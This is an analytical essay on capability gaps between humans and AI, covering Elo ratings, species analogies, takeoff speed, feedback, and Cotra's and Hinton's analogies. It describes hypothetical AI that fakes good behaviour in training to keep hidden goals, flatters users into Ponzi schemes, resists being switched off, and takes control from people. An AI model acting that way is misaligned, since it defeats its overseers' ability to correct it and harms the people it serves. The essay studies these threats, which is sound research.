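# Capability Gaps Between Humans and AI Systems: Analogies, Moderate Gaps and the Role of Feedback

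## What a capability gap is and how it is measured

A capability gap is the difference in performance between two parties on the tasks that matter to their relationship. A chess teacher and a pupil have one, and so do a tax office and a company with better accountants. Capability gaps matter for AI because AI systems already outperform people at some kinds of mental work, and many researchers expect them to eventually do so at most kinds. People would then have to direct, check and sometimes overrule systems that are better than they are at the work.

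Nobody has lived alongside AI systems far more capable than humans, so people who argue about that situation use comparisons. Some think humans would be to advanced AI as gorillas are to humans. Others compare humans to a child among adults, or to an amateur playing a chess engine. These comparisons assume gaps of very different sizes. A child can sometimes catch a parent in a lie, but a gorilla has no way of learning that a government has sold its forest, so a conclusion that follows from one comparison may not follow from another.

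The definition covers only "tasks that matter to their relation". When a surgeon operates on a patient, the gap in surgical skill matters, and whether the patient is the better cook is irrelevant. Between people and AI systems, the relevant tasks include programming, planning, persuasion, breaking into computers, and judging whether somebody else's work is sound. One side can be far ahead on one of these tasks and behind on another.

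### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind can surpass human minds. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting AI systems, quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom was describing enormous leads, but differences in speed, number or quality can produce a gap of any size.

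His example of pure speed is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain on fast hardware. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The timing is right, since four years, nights included, divided by ten thousand is three and a half hours. But the thesis is no better than the one the original person would have written. An emulation of a mediocre mathematics student would work faster than any living mathematician, but its work would still be worse than a good mathematician's.

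A company can gain capability from having many people without gaining speed. The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes in *Superintelligence 5* that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, the retailer reacts as fast as one employee can. Any cleverness the company as a whole applies to theft is in its procedures, which took months or years to develop.

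A machine can also surpass humans in quality without surpassing them in speed or number. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* points out that a machine on restricted hardware could think at human speed and still be far smarter than any person. A single copy of that machine would be far outnumbered by the world's roughly eight billion people.

All of this is reasoning from examples, and nobody has measured how much of one of the three would match a given amount of another. Grace's illustration suggests that the answer depends on the task. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. She finds it unclear what multiplying quality by ten would mean. In her summary, Bostrom's view is that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others.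 If so, a lead in speed would eventually extend to the other two, though this would take time, which people could also use.

### Why a single scale misleads

A well-known picture shows intelligence as a line, with a mouse near one end, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and then a long empty stretch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave Bostrom the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are probably closer together than Einstein and a superintelligence. The picture is a useful warning against treating human genius as the top of the range, but it assumes that each mind's intelligence can be described by a single number.

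The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and the many possible goals and environments cannot be weighed against each other neutrally. If someone scored a system by adding up its weighted results on a list of tasks, another list with different weights, about as reasonable, would give a very different score. In people, skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go together with broader abilities, which would make the score somewhat useful, but that link need not hold for AI systems. Language models already beat the human average on such tests, but it does not follow that they can cope with the range of situations an ordinary adult can.

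Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect of AI "strange intelligence". A system with strange intelligence is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and within a single domain it can produce both brilliant results and errors that hardly any person would make. A ridiculous mistake therefore does not prove that a system lacks general ability, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. Likewise, a spectacular score on one kind of test is little evidence of how well the system would do on other kinds.

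Measured capability profiles are uneven. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) graded test questions by how heavily each one draws on 18 basic capabilities, such as working memory or understanding what other people think, and then profiled six AI systems from their answers. Scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models against a well-educated adult in ten domains and found the worst deficit in storing long-term memories. It gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, an overall score of 57%, the kind of composite that Chilson and Schwitzgebel distrust. Robots also perform poorly on physical work, succeeding at 12% of real household tasks according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

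The objection rules out any overall ranking of minds, but not a comparison on a stated set of tasks. It also weakens as a lead broadens, because a system that is ahead at every task on everybody's list comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a complete lead is unlikely while machines and people are built so differently. They may well be right, but a system can be hard to control if it leads only on the tasks that determine who can stop whom, even if it is bad at others, such as laundry.

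### Percentiles and Elo ratings

One way to measure a gap is to find what share of people a system outperforms. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate each system's percentile in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Percentiles are easy to read, but a system that outperforms everyone in the sample gets the same score whether it does so narrowly or by as much as people outperform chimpanzees.

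The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, has no such ceiling. It is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Equal players have *d* = 0 and an expected score of one half. For the stronger player *d* is negative, so a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)) = 1 / 1.1, or about 91%.

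| Lead of the stronger side | Calculation | Expected score | Ratio of the two sides' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 1 / (1 + 0.316) | 76% | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 points | 1 / (1 + 0.1) | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 points | 1 / (1 + 0.01) | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Every further 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio by ten. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change them. It therefore makes no sense to say that a player rated 2,000 is twice as good as one rated 1,000.

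Elo ratings don't account for the stakes of a game. An expected score of 99% over a hundred games can mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws, and for some purposes these results are very different. With a rating difference of 800 points and no draws, the weaker side wins about one game in 101, which gives it a 63% chance of at least one win in a hundred independent games. That is tolerable if one win is all it needs, for example because catching a single act of sabotage would lead the operators to shut a system down. But if a single loss is fatal, the same rating difference leaves the weaker side with about a 1% chance of surviving the first game.

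The scale also requires a contest with two sides, fixed rules and a result. Proving a theorem, for example, involves no opponent. A reviewer checking a program is not trying to write a better one, and even a much weaker programmer than the author may notice that it deletes the wrong files. Statisticians can partly solve this by treating each test question as an opponent with its own difficulty, and Burnell and colleagues mention such models as a way to score their tests. The scores depend on which questions are in the test, so the problem of weights returns.

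### Moderate and extreme gaps

A moderate gap is no wider than those found between people, such as the gap between a novice and an expert or a child and an adult. An extreme gap, such as the one between humans and chimpanzees or ants, is wider than any between people.

A moderate gap can still be large. The gap between a chess beginner rated 800 and a grandmaster rated 2,800 counts as moderate because both players are human, yet under the Elo formula the grandmaster's expected score is 100,000 times the beginner's. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody plays enough such games to check it, but the beginner has no realistic hope of winning.

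These definitions refer only to performance. Most people care about the size of a gap because they want to know whether the weaker party can still correct the stronger. But whether moderate gaps leave room for correction is in dispute, and defining them as gaps that do would assume the answer. Suppose a fraudster fools competent auditors until the money is gone. Under a performance definition, this case is evidence that correction can fail inside a moderate gap. If moderate gaps had to allow correction, the gap would be classed as extreme, and the case would no longer be a counterexample. That definition would also be impossible to apply in advance, since people would learn which sort of gap they faced only when they tried to correct something.

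Correction also depends on more than ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Propensities include how willingly it takes risks and how well its aims match human values. A very capable system might be easy to correct if it does not resist, while a less capable one that acts fast and in many copies might do its damage before anyone checks.

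### Feedback and takeoff

Feedback is information about a system's failures that reaches people early enough, and in a clear enough form, for them to correct the system or its successors. For example, an error provides feedback if operators see it the same afternoon and can trace its cause. This definition excludes flaws discovered only after irreparable damage, however instructive, and warnings buried in logs too long for anyone to read.

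A gap in speed alone can disrupt the timing of oversight. An overseer is the person or AI system that judges another system's work. Bostrom's emulation is no cleverer than its overseer but runs at ten thousand times the speed of a brain. During the overseer's eight-hour day, it does 80,000 hours of thinking, or about nine years' worth.

Feedback works less well when a system fails in ways that are strange to people. Prunty and colleagues argue that whether people can predict where a system will fail matters more than how often it fails. If failures follow from recognisable features of a task, an organisation can put human checks at those points. Otherwise, it must review everything or accept an unknown risk. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), AI systems differ from people in the type of their failures as well as the number, so people misjudge how a system's behaviour on one task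 will carry over to the next. If that is correct, a system with a modest lead over people but strange failures could be harder to supervise than one with a larger lead whose mistakes people can predict, as an experienced teacher can predict pupils' mistakes.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration into three classes, which Grace lists in *Superintelligence 6*: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Some writers who now argue for a "slow takeoff" mean one lasting only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Plainer terms are "sudden" for a takeoff of days or weeks and "gradual" for one of years. People who expect a sudden takeoff usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and progress accelerates.

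A "moderate takeoff" refers to the speed at which AI capabilities grow, while a "moderate gap" refers to the size of the difference between human and AI capabilities. A takeoff of eighteen months is moderate in Bostrom's sense, but if completed it ends in an extreme gap, because every completed takeoff ends far beyond the human range. Its duration affects how long AI systems remain within that range on the way. A very fast jump could also leave a moderate gap, for example if a system went overnight from the level of an average programmer to that of the best programmer alive and stopped there.

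Researchers then need evidence to determine how wide the gap will be in the years when people entrust AI systems with work whose failure nobody could undo, and whether people can correct errors while the gap widens.

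## Comparisons with other species: the case for an extreme gap

Extreme capability gaps already exist between humans and other animals, and writers have long used them to imagine life alongside more capable machines. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the opponents of machinery predict that humans will eventually rank at least as far below machines as the beasts of the field rank below humans. Authors today mostly choose gorillas, chimpanzees or ants for the comparison, and one uses slow-motion film. These comparisons lead to different conclusions, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

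### The four comparisons

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) named the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. In the comparison, humans take the place of gorillas, and much more intelligent machines take the place of humans. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with such machines, but he doesn't conclude that they will share the gorillas' fate.

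Russell writes that if people had only a fear of smarter machines to go on, the only plausible response would be to try to ban general-purpose AI. He thinks governments and companies are unlikely to do that and would struggle to enforce a ban. So he looks for a specific reason why a more intelligent machine would do harm. He uses the comparison with gorillas to raise that question, but answers it with a separate argument, that the objectives people give to machines tend to leave out things people care about.

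Yudkowsky prefers the comparison with chimpanzees, which he used in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Chollet, an AI researcher, had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky answered that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He concluded that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the power to shape the environment.

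He also explains why the weaker side may not see what is happening. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for a modern air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the relation between temperature and pressure that it relies on. A chimpanzee is much further from understanding a human plan. If people were in the same position with an AI system, they could read its plans in full and still not know what the plans were for.

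In an earlier book chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) also used chimpanzees to argue that arriving first matters. He called *Homo sapiens* a first mover because, although chimpanzees are our close cousins, humans got to technology slightly earlier and ended up with all of it. By analogy, the future might depend mainly on whichever AI system first crosses a comparable threshold.

When somebody suggests that advanced AI systems would trade with humans instead of killing them, a common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) takes its title from this reply. In the analogy, humans are to advanced AI systems as ants are to humans, and the conclusion is that a party so much weaker has nothing to bargain with that the stronger one couldn't simply take.

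Andrew Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* illustrates a gap in speed alone. Critch recommends pausing a conversation to show a video of people moving so slowly that they could be statues, then asking the listener to imagine AI systems that decide and act ten million times faster than people. Such systems would gain ten million years of experience in one calendar year, and humans would be to them roughly what plants are to humans. The listener should then be able to see many ways a civilisation of such systems could leave no humans alive, without having to believe any single story about how it happens.

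Critch tried the plant comparison on about 30 people, showing the video to half of them, and found that those who watched it spent more time thinking up failures themselves. This is some evidence that the video influences viewers, but it has no bearing on whether the speed is realistic.

The ten million figure apparently comes from dividing a processor's clock rate, about a billion cycles a second, by a neuron's maximum firing rate, roughly one hundred times a second. But a single thought takes many processor cycles, so an AI need not think faster than a human by the same ratio. One reader of the post considers a hundredfold advantage much more plausible. Another calculates from the frame rates that the clip meant to illustrate the figure probably slows the world by a factor of about 26, nearly 400,000 times less than ten million.

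Bodies and machines also limit what a fast mind can do. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved a hundred times faster would need about ten thousand times the energy. A fast system would also have to wait for people whenever it needed their cooperation, though it could use that time, for example to hold thousands of other conversations. No two people differ a hundredfold in thinking speed, so even a hundredfold advantage would be an extreme gap on tasks limited by thinking time.

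### The gorilla argument in premises

Russell only asks a question, but many people hear the gorilla comparison as an argument that humans will lose control. That argument needs at least six premises:

1. Humans and gorillas share ancestors and still differ little in their biology.
2. Humans nevertheless decide what happens to gorillas, and gorillas can't prevent it.
3. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
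4. AI systems will one day exceed human intelligence by a similar or larger margin.
5. Those systems will have aims that conflict with human needs, or will be indifferent to humans.
6. Nothing people do while they design and train the systems will stop the systems from taking control.

If all six are true, humans lose control of their future as gorillas did.

The comparison supports premises 1 and 2, partly supports premise 3, and leaves premises 4, 5 and 6 open. According to the Taipei Times (2024), humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes, so a small biological difference can lead to an enormous difference in power. The gap between the two species shows that large differences between minds are possible, but it doesn't show that anybody will build a machine that far ahead of humans. It also doesn't show what goals an AI system would have. Some humans clear gorilla habitat and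 others protect it, and the gorillas' prospects depend on which group prevails.

Russell defends the link between intelligence and power against Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees either. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. This is a good reply, and it is consistent with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale, which still allows that one party can dominate another without leading on every task.

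But other pairs of species don't fit the pattern seen between humans and other apes. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which sometimes kill them, and that the cleverest animal in a region doesn't generally control the others. The post suggests that humans crossed a qualitative divide that let them turn intelligence into power. It says a second divide may lie between humans and future AI, but finds no reason to be 90% confident of one.

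### Humans as universal learners

Perhaps the divide between chimpanzees and humans is the only one of its kind, and no similar divide separates humans from AI systems. A person with pen, paper and enough time can follow any argument broken into small enough steps, much as an ordinary computer can run any program that fits in its memory. On this view, an AI system might think faster than people and keep more in mind at once, but it would have no ideas as inaccessible to humans as algebra is to chimpanzees.

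*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) quotes two writers who hold a similar view. The economist Robin Hanson responds to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have whole sciences of mind that also apply to minds better than their own. The author Ramez Naam considers the extreme case of a computer built around an entire star, and notes that humans already know the physics that limits how much it could compute and how quickly its parts could exchange signals.

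Humans may not be universal in this sense. Many people could not work out quantum mechanics from scratch even if they had a laptop and never aged. If only some humans are universal learners, the claim needs a criterion for which ones. If universality comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason why the most intelligent human should have the highest degree possible. An observer who had met only ants and chimpanzees might also have assumed that nothing could be more intelligent than a chimpanzee.

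The objection that humans are universal learners does little for safety, even if it is right. It implies that humans, unlike gorillas, could eventually understand what went wrong, but feedback is useful only if they understand it soon enough. Checking an argument usually takes less time than inventing it, but people would still fall behind a system that thinks a hundred times faster than they do and produces arguments all day. Knowing the physical limits on a computer the size of a solar system is also not enough to predict what it will do on a given day.

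### Brains or culture

A more damaging objection is that better brains alone can't explain why humans dominate other species, because humans had those brains long before they became dominant. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, notes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which Chapman attributes to culture.

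Vinding develops the point furthest. He grants that humans, with brains about three times as large, beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks. But he gives more weight to humans' ability to learn language, their strong inclination to learn from each other, and their ability to cooperate well within their groups. Over thousands of years these traits produced symbolic knowledge, such as physics, and technology that each generation improves. Both were steps from zero to one, and he argues that nobody can take such a step twice. Humans have already gone from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets, so a mind that predicts the same motion somewhat better, however clever it is, is refining an existing ability.

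If this is right, comparing a modern human with a chimpanzee is mostly comparing a member of a civilisation with an animal that has none. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example supports the same point, contrary to his intent, because people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017 and lacked only the knowledge accumulated since. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* add examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers who could not survive where local hunter-gatherers did, and isolated societies that lost the ability to make boats once their population fell too low.

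Another forum post, *How Smart Are Humans?*, develops the objection into the hypothesis that humans alone have an innate capacity for complex language and are otherwise perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. As far as the author can tell, this would fit what we observe. If so, AI progress would produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because the jump to language happens only once.

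Chollet had pointed to feral children, who grow up outside human culture and don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI piece that children have always grown up among other people, so evolution didn't select for minds that could develop without them, and this doesn't show that engineers can't build such minds. He gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Human players build on the skill of earlier masters, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself. The example is weaker than it looks, because Go has exact rules and a program can generate millions of games, each with a clear result. An AI system building up its own knowledge of medicine or politics would have to wait to see how patients responded or elections turned out.

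The better reply is that culture was decisive, but AI systems would be better at it than humans. A human expert takes twenty to thirty years to train and eventually dies. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* contrasts training a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person with copying that person, which would be possible if the person were software. AI systems might also be able to merge their knowledge directly, while humans have to explain theirs in words. Today's language models are already trained on much of the human written record, so they start with the culture that gorillas never had.

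Vinding is probably right that a bigger brain alone would not repeat the rise of humans, but his argument doesn't show that copying and merging are minor improvements. They might be another step from zero to one, and nobody can measure that in advance.

The source of the advantage also affects what overseers could do about it. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that unchecked AI systems would get most of the power on Earth even if each one were only as clever as a human. But if their strength lay in numbers and communication, people could keep the copies from talking freely, ration their memory and processors, and still get useful work out of them. A commenter objects that a group of systems far smarter than any group of humans is as hard to supervise as one brilliant system. Both may be right at different stages, since the restrictions would have to be in place before the copies started to work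 as a group. The restrictions would also mean giving up whatever the group could have produced.

### Who made whom

Gorillas' ancestors produced humans by accident, whereas humans who built a machine that outsmarted them would, as the Taipei Times notes, be doing it on purpose. AI developers choose what their systems learn, test them on practice problems, and discard the ones that behave badly, none of which apes did with early humans. Developers can also examine the numbers inside a system, though they understand only part of what they find. Russell himself says that people have some influence over AI, unlike an alien invasion.

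The difference between the two cases that matters most for feedback is that the people who build AI systems can correct them for a period before any extreme gap exists. The gorillas' ancestors had no comparable opportunity.

Russell replies that making a thing isn't the same as controlling it. He imagines a future system with the objective of curing cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more medical trials. It is pursuing exactly the objective its designers chose. The designers couldn't count on switching it off either. A machine with the objective of fetching coffee can't fetch it once it has been turned off, so a sufficiently intelligent one would act to prevent anyone from turning it off.

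The strength of this reply depends on the size of the gap. Russell expects developers of self-driving cars to find many failures in simulators or in test drives with a professional ready to take the wheel, because driving has local effects and the cars are not very intelligent. He thinks there would be no simulators and no second attempts for superintelligent systems with global reach. The gorilla comparison leaves out the period between these two cases, when developers can still test a system that is ahead of them at some tasks. It is uncertain whether they would use that period well. Russell puts the value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars, which gives companies and governments a strong motive to keep going after a bad test result.

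### Talking and trading

Grace thinks the people who say that we don't trade with ants are wrong about why. Ants could do plenty of things worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or leaving a house before the owner poisons them. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so she allows a wage of $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony could carry off some 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria.

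Humans can't communicate with ants, so they don't hire them. Nobody can tell a colony what the job is or promise it sugar afterwards, and an ant may be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. AI systems and humans can already talk to each other. Grace expects some people to answer that an AI system's concepts would be too advanced for a conversation with us, but even a deal as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be very useful to both humans and ants.

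She concedes that the comparison might be too favorable to humans in another respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI systems may at some point do everything that humans do, which would leave humans with less to offer than ants have now. Her argument also shows only that trade would be possible. Under the economic theorem of comparative advantage, two parties who can each make something the other wants will do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* raises the harder objection that this assumes being left alone is an option. The theorem doesn't rule out that the stronger party could do even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property.

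Being able to talk with an AI system improves people's chances of correcting mistakes, though it doesn't guarantee them good treatment. They can ask the system what it is doing and why, and check its answer against what it does. The answer may be false, and a persuasive system could use conversation to mislead them. Ants can't question the people building a road through their colony, so the ant comparison fails on the point that matters most for feedback.

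### Analogies without a model

Some critics would give up these comparisons, at least as arguments. They complain that an analogy gives people the impression of a definite and credible model of AI when there is no such model behind it. People also choose the animal to suit their conclusion. For example, warnings about AI have used the case of someone who raises a baby chimpanzee, which may tear his face off as an adult. Nobody seems to have explained why AI is more like a chimpanzee than a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and which usually turns out well.

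Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes a more specific case against treating AI as a new species. The metaphor can lead people to reason that a system with three times as many parameters as a human brain has connections will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Barak accepts that an AI system resembling an individual creature will exist one day, but he doubts that all or even most powerful systems will be like that. Intelligence evolved together with goals and the drive to pursue them, but engineers may be able to build intelligence without that drive or those goals.

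Defenders reply that the comparisons are only meant to show what is possible. One case is enough for that, and gorillas did lose control of their future to a relative with a somewhat different brain. To show that the same outcome is likely for humans, one would have to collect all the relevant cases, including the leopards and the golden retrievers, or describe how an actual AI system would take control. Defenders can fairly add that critics also extend familiar experience to machines that don't exist yet, for example when they expect people to train AI systems on human writing, inspect them, and gradually fit them into human jobs.

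In 2026 a critic made a related complaint about how people dismiss precedents that point the other way. When someone observes that earlier technologies arrived slowly, or that past predictions of doom failed, a common answer is that AI is different. The critic worries that this answer can be used against any precedent. Superintelligence belongs to no class of past events, so no record applies to it. Any practical obstacle disappears if one assumes enough intelligence to get around it. And since nobody has specified the system, one can assume it differs from the precedent in whatever way the argument requires. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives to consult, so nobody should be very confident in armchair deductions about an unprecedented machine.

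This warning is fair, but some of the differences are specific enough to examine. Electric motors didn't do office work, and no earlier machine could copy a trained worker in minutes. Someone who names such a difference and explains what follows from it gives a reason others can test. The complaint does apply to anyone who treats the gorillas as a serious precedent but dismisses the history of technology because AI is different, since an AI system differs from an early human at least as much as it differs from a power station.

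### Why the comparison has no date

The species comparison is good evidence that extreme gaps can exist and that the losing side may have no way to reverse them. It is also strong evidence against the idea that a small difference in design must lead to a small difference in power. It doesn't show when such a gap might open between humans and AI.

The lineages of humans and gorillas split ten million years ago. *Homo sapiens* has existed for perhaps 200,000 of those years, farming for about 12,000 and writing for about 5,000. An observer who visited at a random moment in that period would almost certainly have arrived before farming began and seen no sign of human dominance. People can cite this history to support a gradual takeoff, because it took millions of years, or a sudden one, because change was so fast at the end. Neither interpretation applies to AI, because evolution needed generations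 for each change, while developers train new systems within months.

The comparison also covers only today's humans and today's gorillas, when the gap is at its full width. It leaves out the long period when the two sides were close. People who oversee AI systems might still be able to correct them during a similar period.

The comparison with apes provides no date for an extreme gap, so predicting one requires a separate claim about speed. Yudkowsky makes such a claim by placing the village idiot next to Einstein, which implies that AI systems would cross the human range quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) examines this claim. Barak makes another in the Windows on Theory essay. If the hardest human skill takes a thousand times as much computing power to match as the easiest, and progress comes only from computing power that doubles every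 two years, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years. AI systems would then spend about twenty years ahead of people at some skills and behind them at others. Faster growth in spending or better algorithms would shorten that period. Both estimates depend on assumptions about computing and human skills, which researchers can check against the record of AI progress.

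## Comparisons between people: children, experts and conquerors

Comparisons between people show a wider range of outcomes than the gorilla comparison, which has only one. People live with wide gaps in ability all the time. Children depend on parents, patients on surgeons, and investors on fund managers whose work they can't check. Most of these arrangements go tolerably well, but some go terribly, and a few of the worst involved differences in capability that appear small. All these gaps are moderate because both parties are human, so they are the best historical evidence of how a moderate gap affects the weaker side.

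### A child who must hire adults

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) uses an analogy to explain why people may struggle to train AI systems more capable than themselves. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to ask for advice. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, including scheduling dentist appointments. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help the child over the long run. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who have their own plans and want the money and power.

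The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good five-year plan from a bad one that sounds good. The child could pick whoever makes the decisions the child would make, but a company run on an eight-year-old's judgement would soon fail, and a Schemer could imitate that judgement until the contract was signed. Or the child could give several applicants temporary control and keep whoever earned the most money and made the child happiest. That test rewards skill, flattery and patient fraud alike, and the fortune may be gone before the child is old enough to see the mistake.

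The child stands for the people who train an AI model. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, an algorithm makes a huge number of small adjustments to a model's internal connections so that it scores better, and the trainers mostly see only its outward behaviour. Cotra's example of a Sycophant is a financial model that earns approval when its clients seem to make money, and so learns to put them into Ponzi schemes. Her example of a Schemer is a drug-designing model that develops a drive to understand physics and chemistry because such understanding helped it early in training. Once it knows enough to work out that it is in training, it behaves exactly as a Saint would, so that training doesn't remove the drive. After its release it turns to physics.

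Cotra assumes that the weaker party can't tell good motives from bad ones by watching behaviour, and that bad ones are common enough to matter, though she doesn't assume that the stronger party is hostile. Both assumptions can be disputed. She reports that some optimists doubt that trained models will have long-term goals at all, while others expect that the easiest model for training to find will roughly share the spirit of what its trainers wanted.

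She also removes nearly everything that protects rich children in real life. Her heir sees no résumés and calls no references, and no relative, lawyer or court monitors the new chief executive. A real eight-year-old heir would judge business plans just as badly, but a trustee would hold the shares, auditors would check the books, and a judge could remove the trustee. Lacking independent adults like these puts her heir in at least as much danger as being eight does.

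Whether it is fair to leave such people out depends on how capable AI systems are. While AI systems outperform humans on only some tasks, human specialists and rival AI systems can do part of the trustee's job. If AI systems outperformed humans on every task, any auditor good enough would have to be another AI system.

### Toddlers in charge, and a mother with a baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, compares people to young children. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he warned that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. In MacDailyNews' version, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), the adult works for a playground of three-year-olds.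 Hinton is arguing against companies that plan to stay dominant over submissive AI systems, because formal authority would help them about as little as it would help the children.

The adult in this comparison wants something that the toddlers would refuse if they understood it. Hinton expects the same of AI systems because more control would help them with almost any task, as would staying in existence, which Russell's coffee-fetching machine illustrates. But adults who look after three-year-olds also outwit them every day, for example to get them into a coat, and the children are better off for it. The gap in ability lets adults get their way, but what they use it for depends on their motives.

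Hinton expects the gap to grow beyond this size. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January 2026 lecture in Hobart, he expects superintelligent systems to be at least as far ahead of people as an adult is of a three-year-old. A larger gap than that would be extreme, and no comparison between people would fit it.

Hinton proposes accepting the gap in intelligence and making AI systems care about people. He says a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he explained that evolution has strongly shaped mothers to respond to their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares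 about it. He argues that an AI system that cared more about people than about itself could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off. If one such system went rogue, he expects that only the others could restrain it.

He admits he doesn't know how to build this. He was still recommending it at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) noted that researchers had no reliable method for it. Others dislike the aim itself. Egan reports that the AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li called it the wrong way to frame the problem, because she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather people and AI systems collaborate.

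"Control" also overstates what a baby does. A baby can signal by crying that something is wrong, but its mother decides what. For decades in the twentieth century, doctors in many countries advised parents to lay babies on their stomachs to sleep, which raised the risk of cot death. Devoted mothers followed the advice, and their babies could not correct it. Researchers discovered the error only when they compared the deaths. An AI system that cared about people but misjudged what was good for them could make the same sort of mistake, and its good motives would not reveal it.

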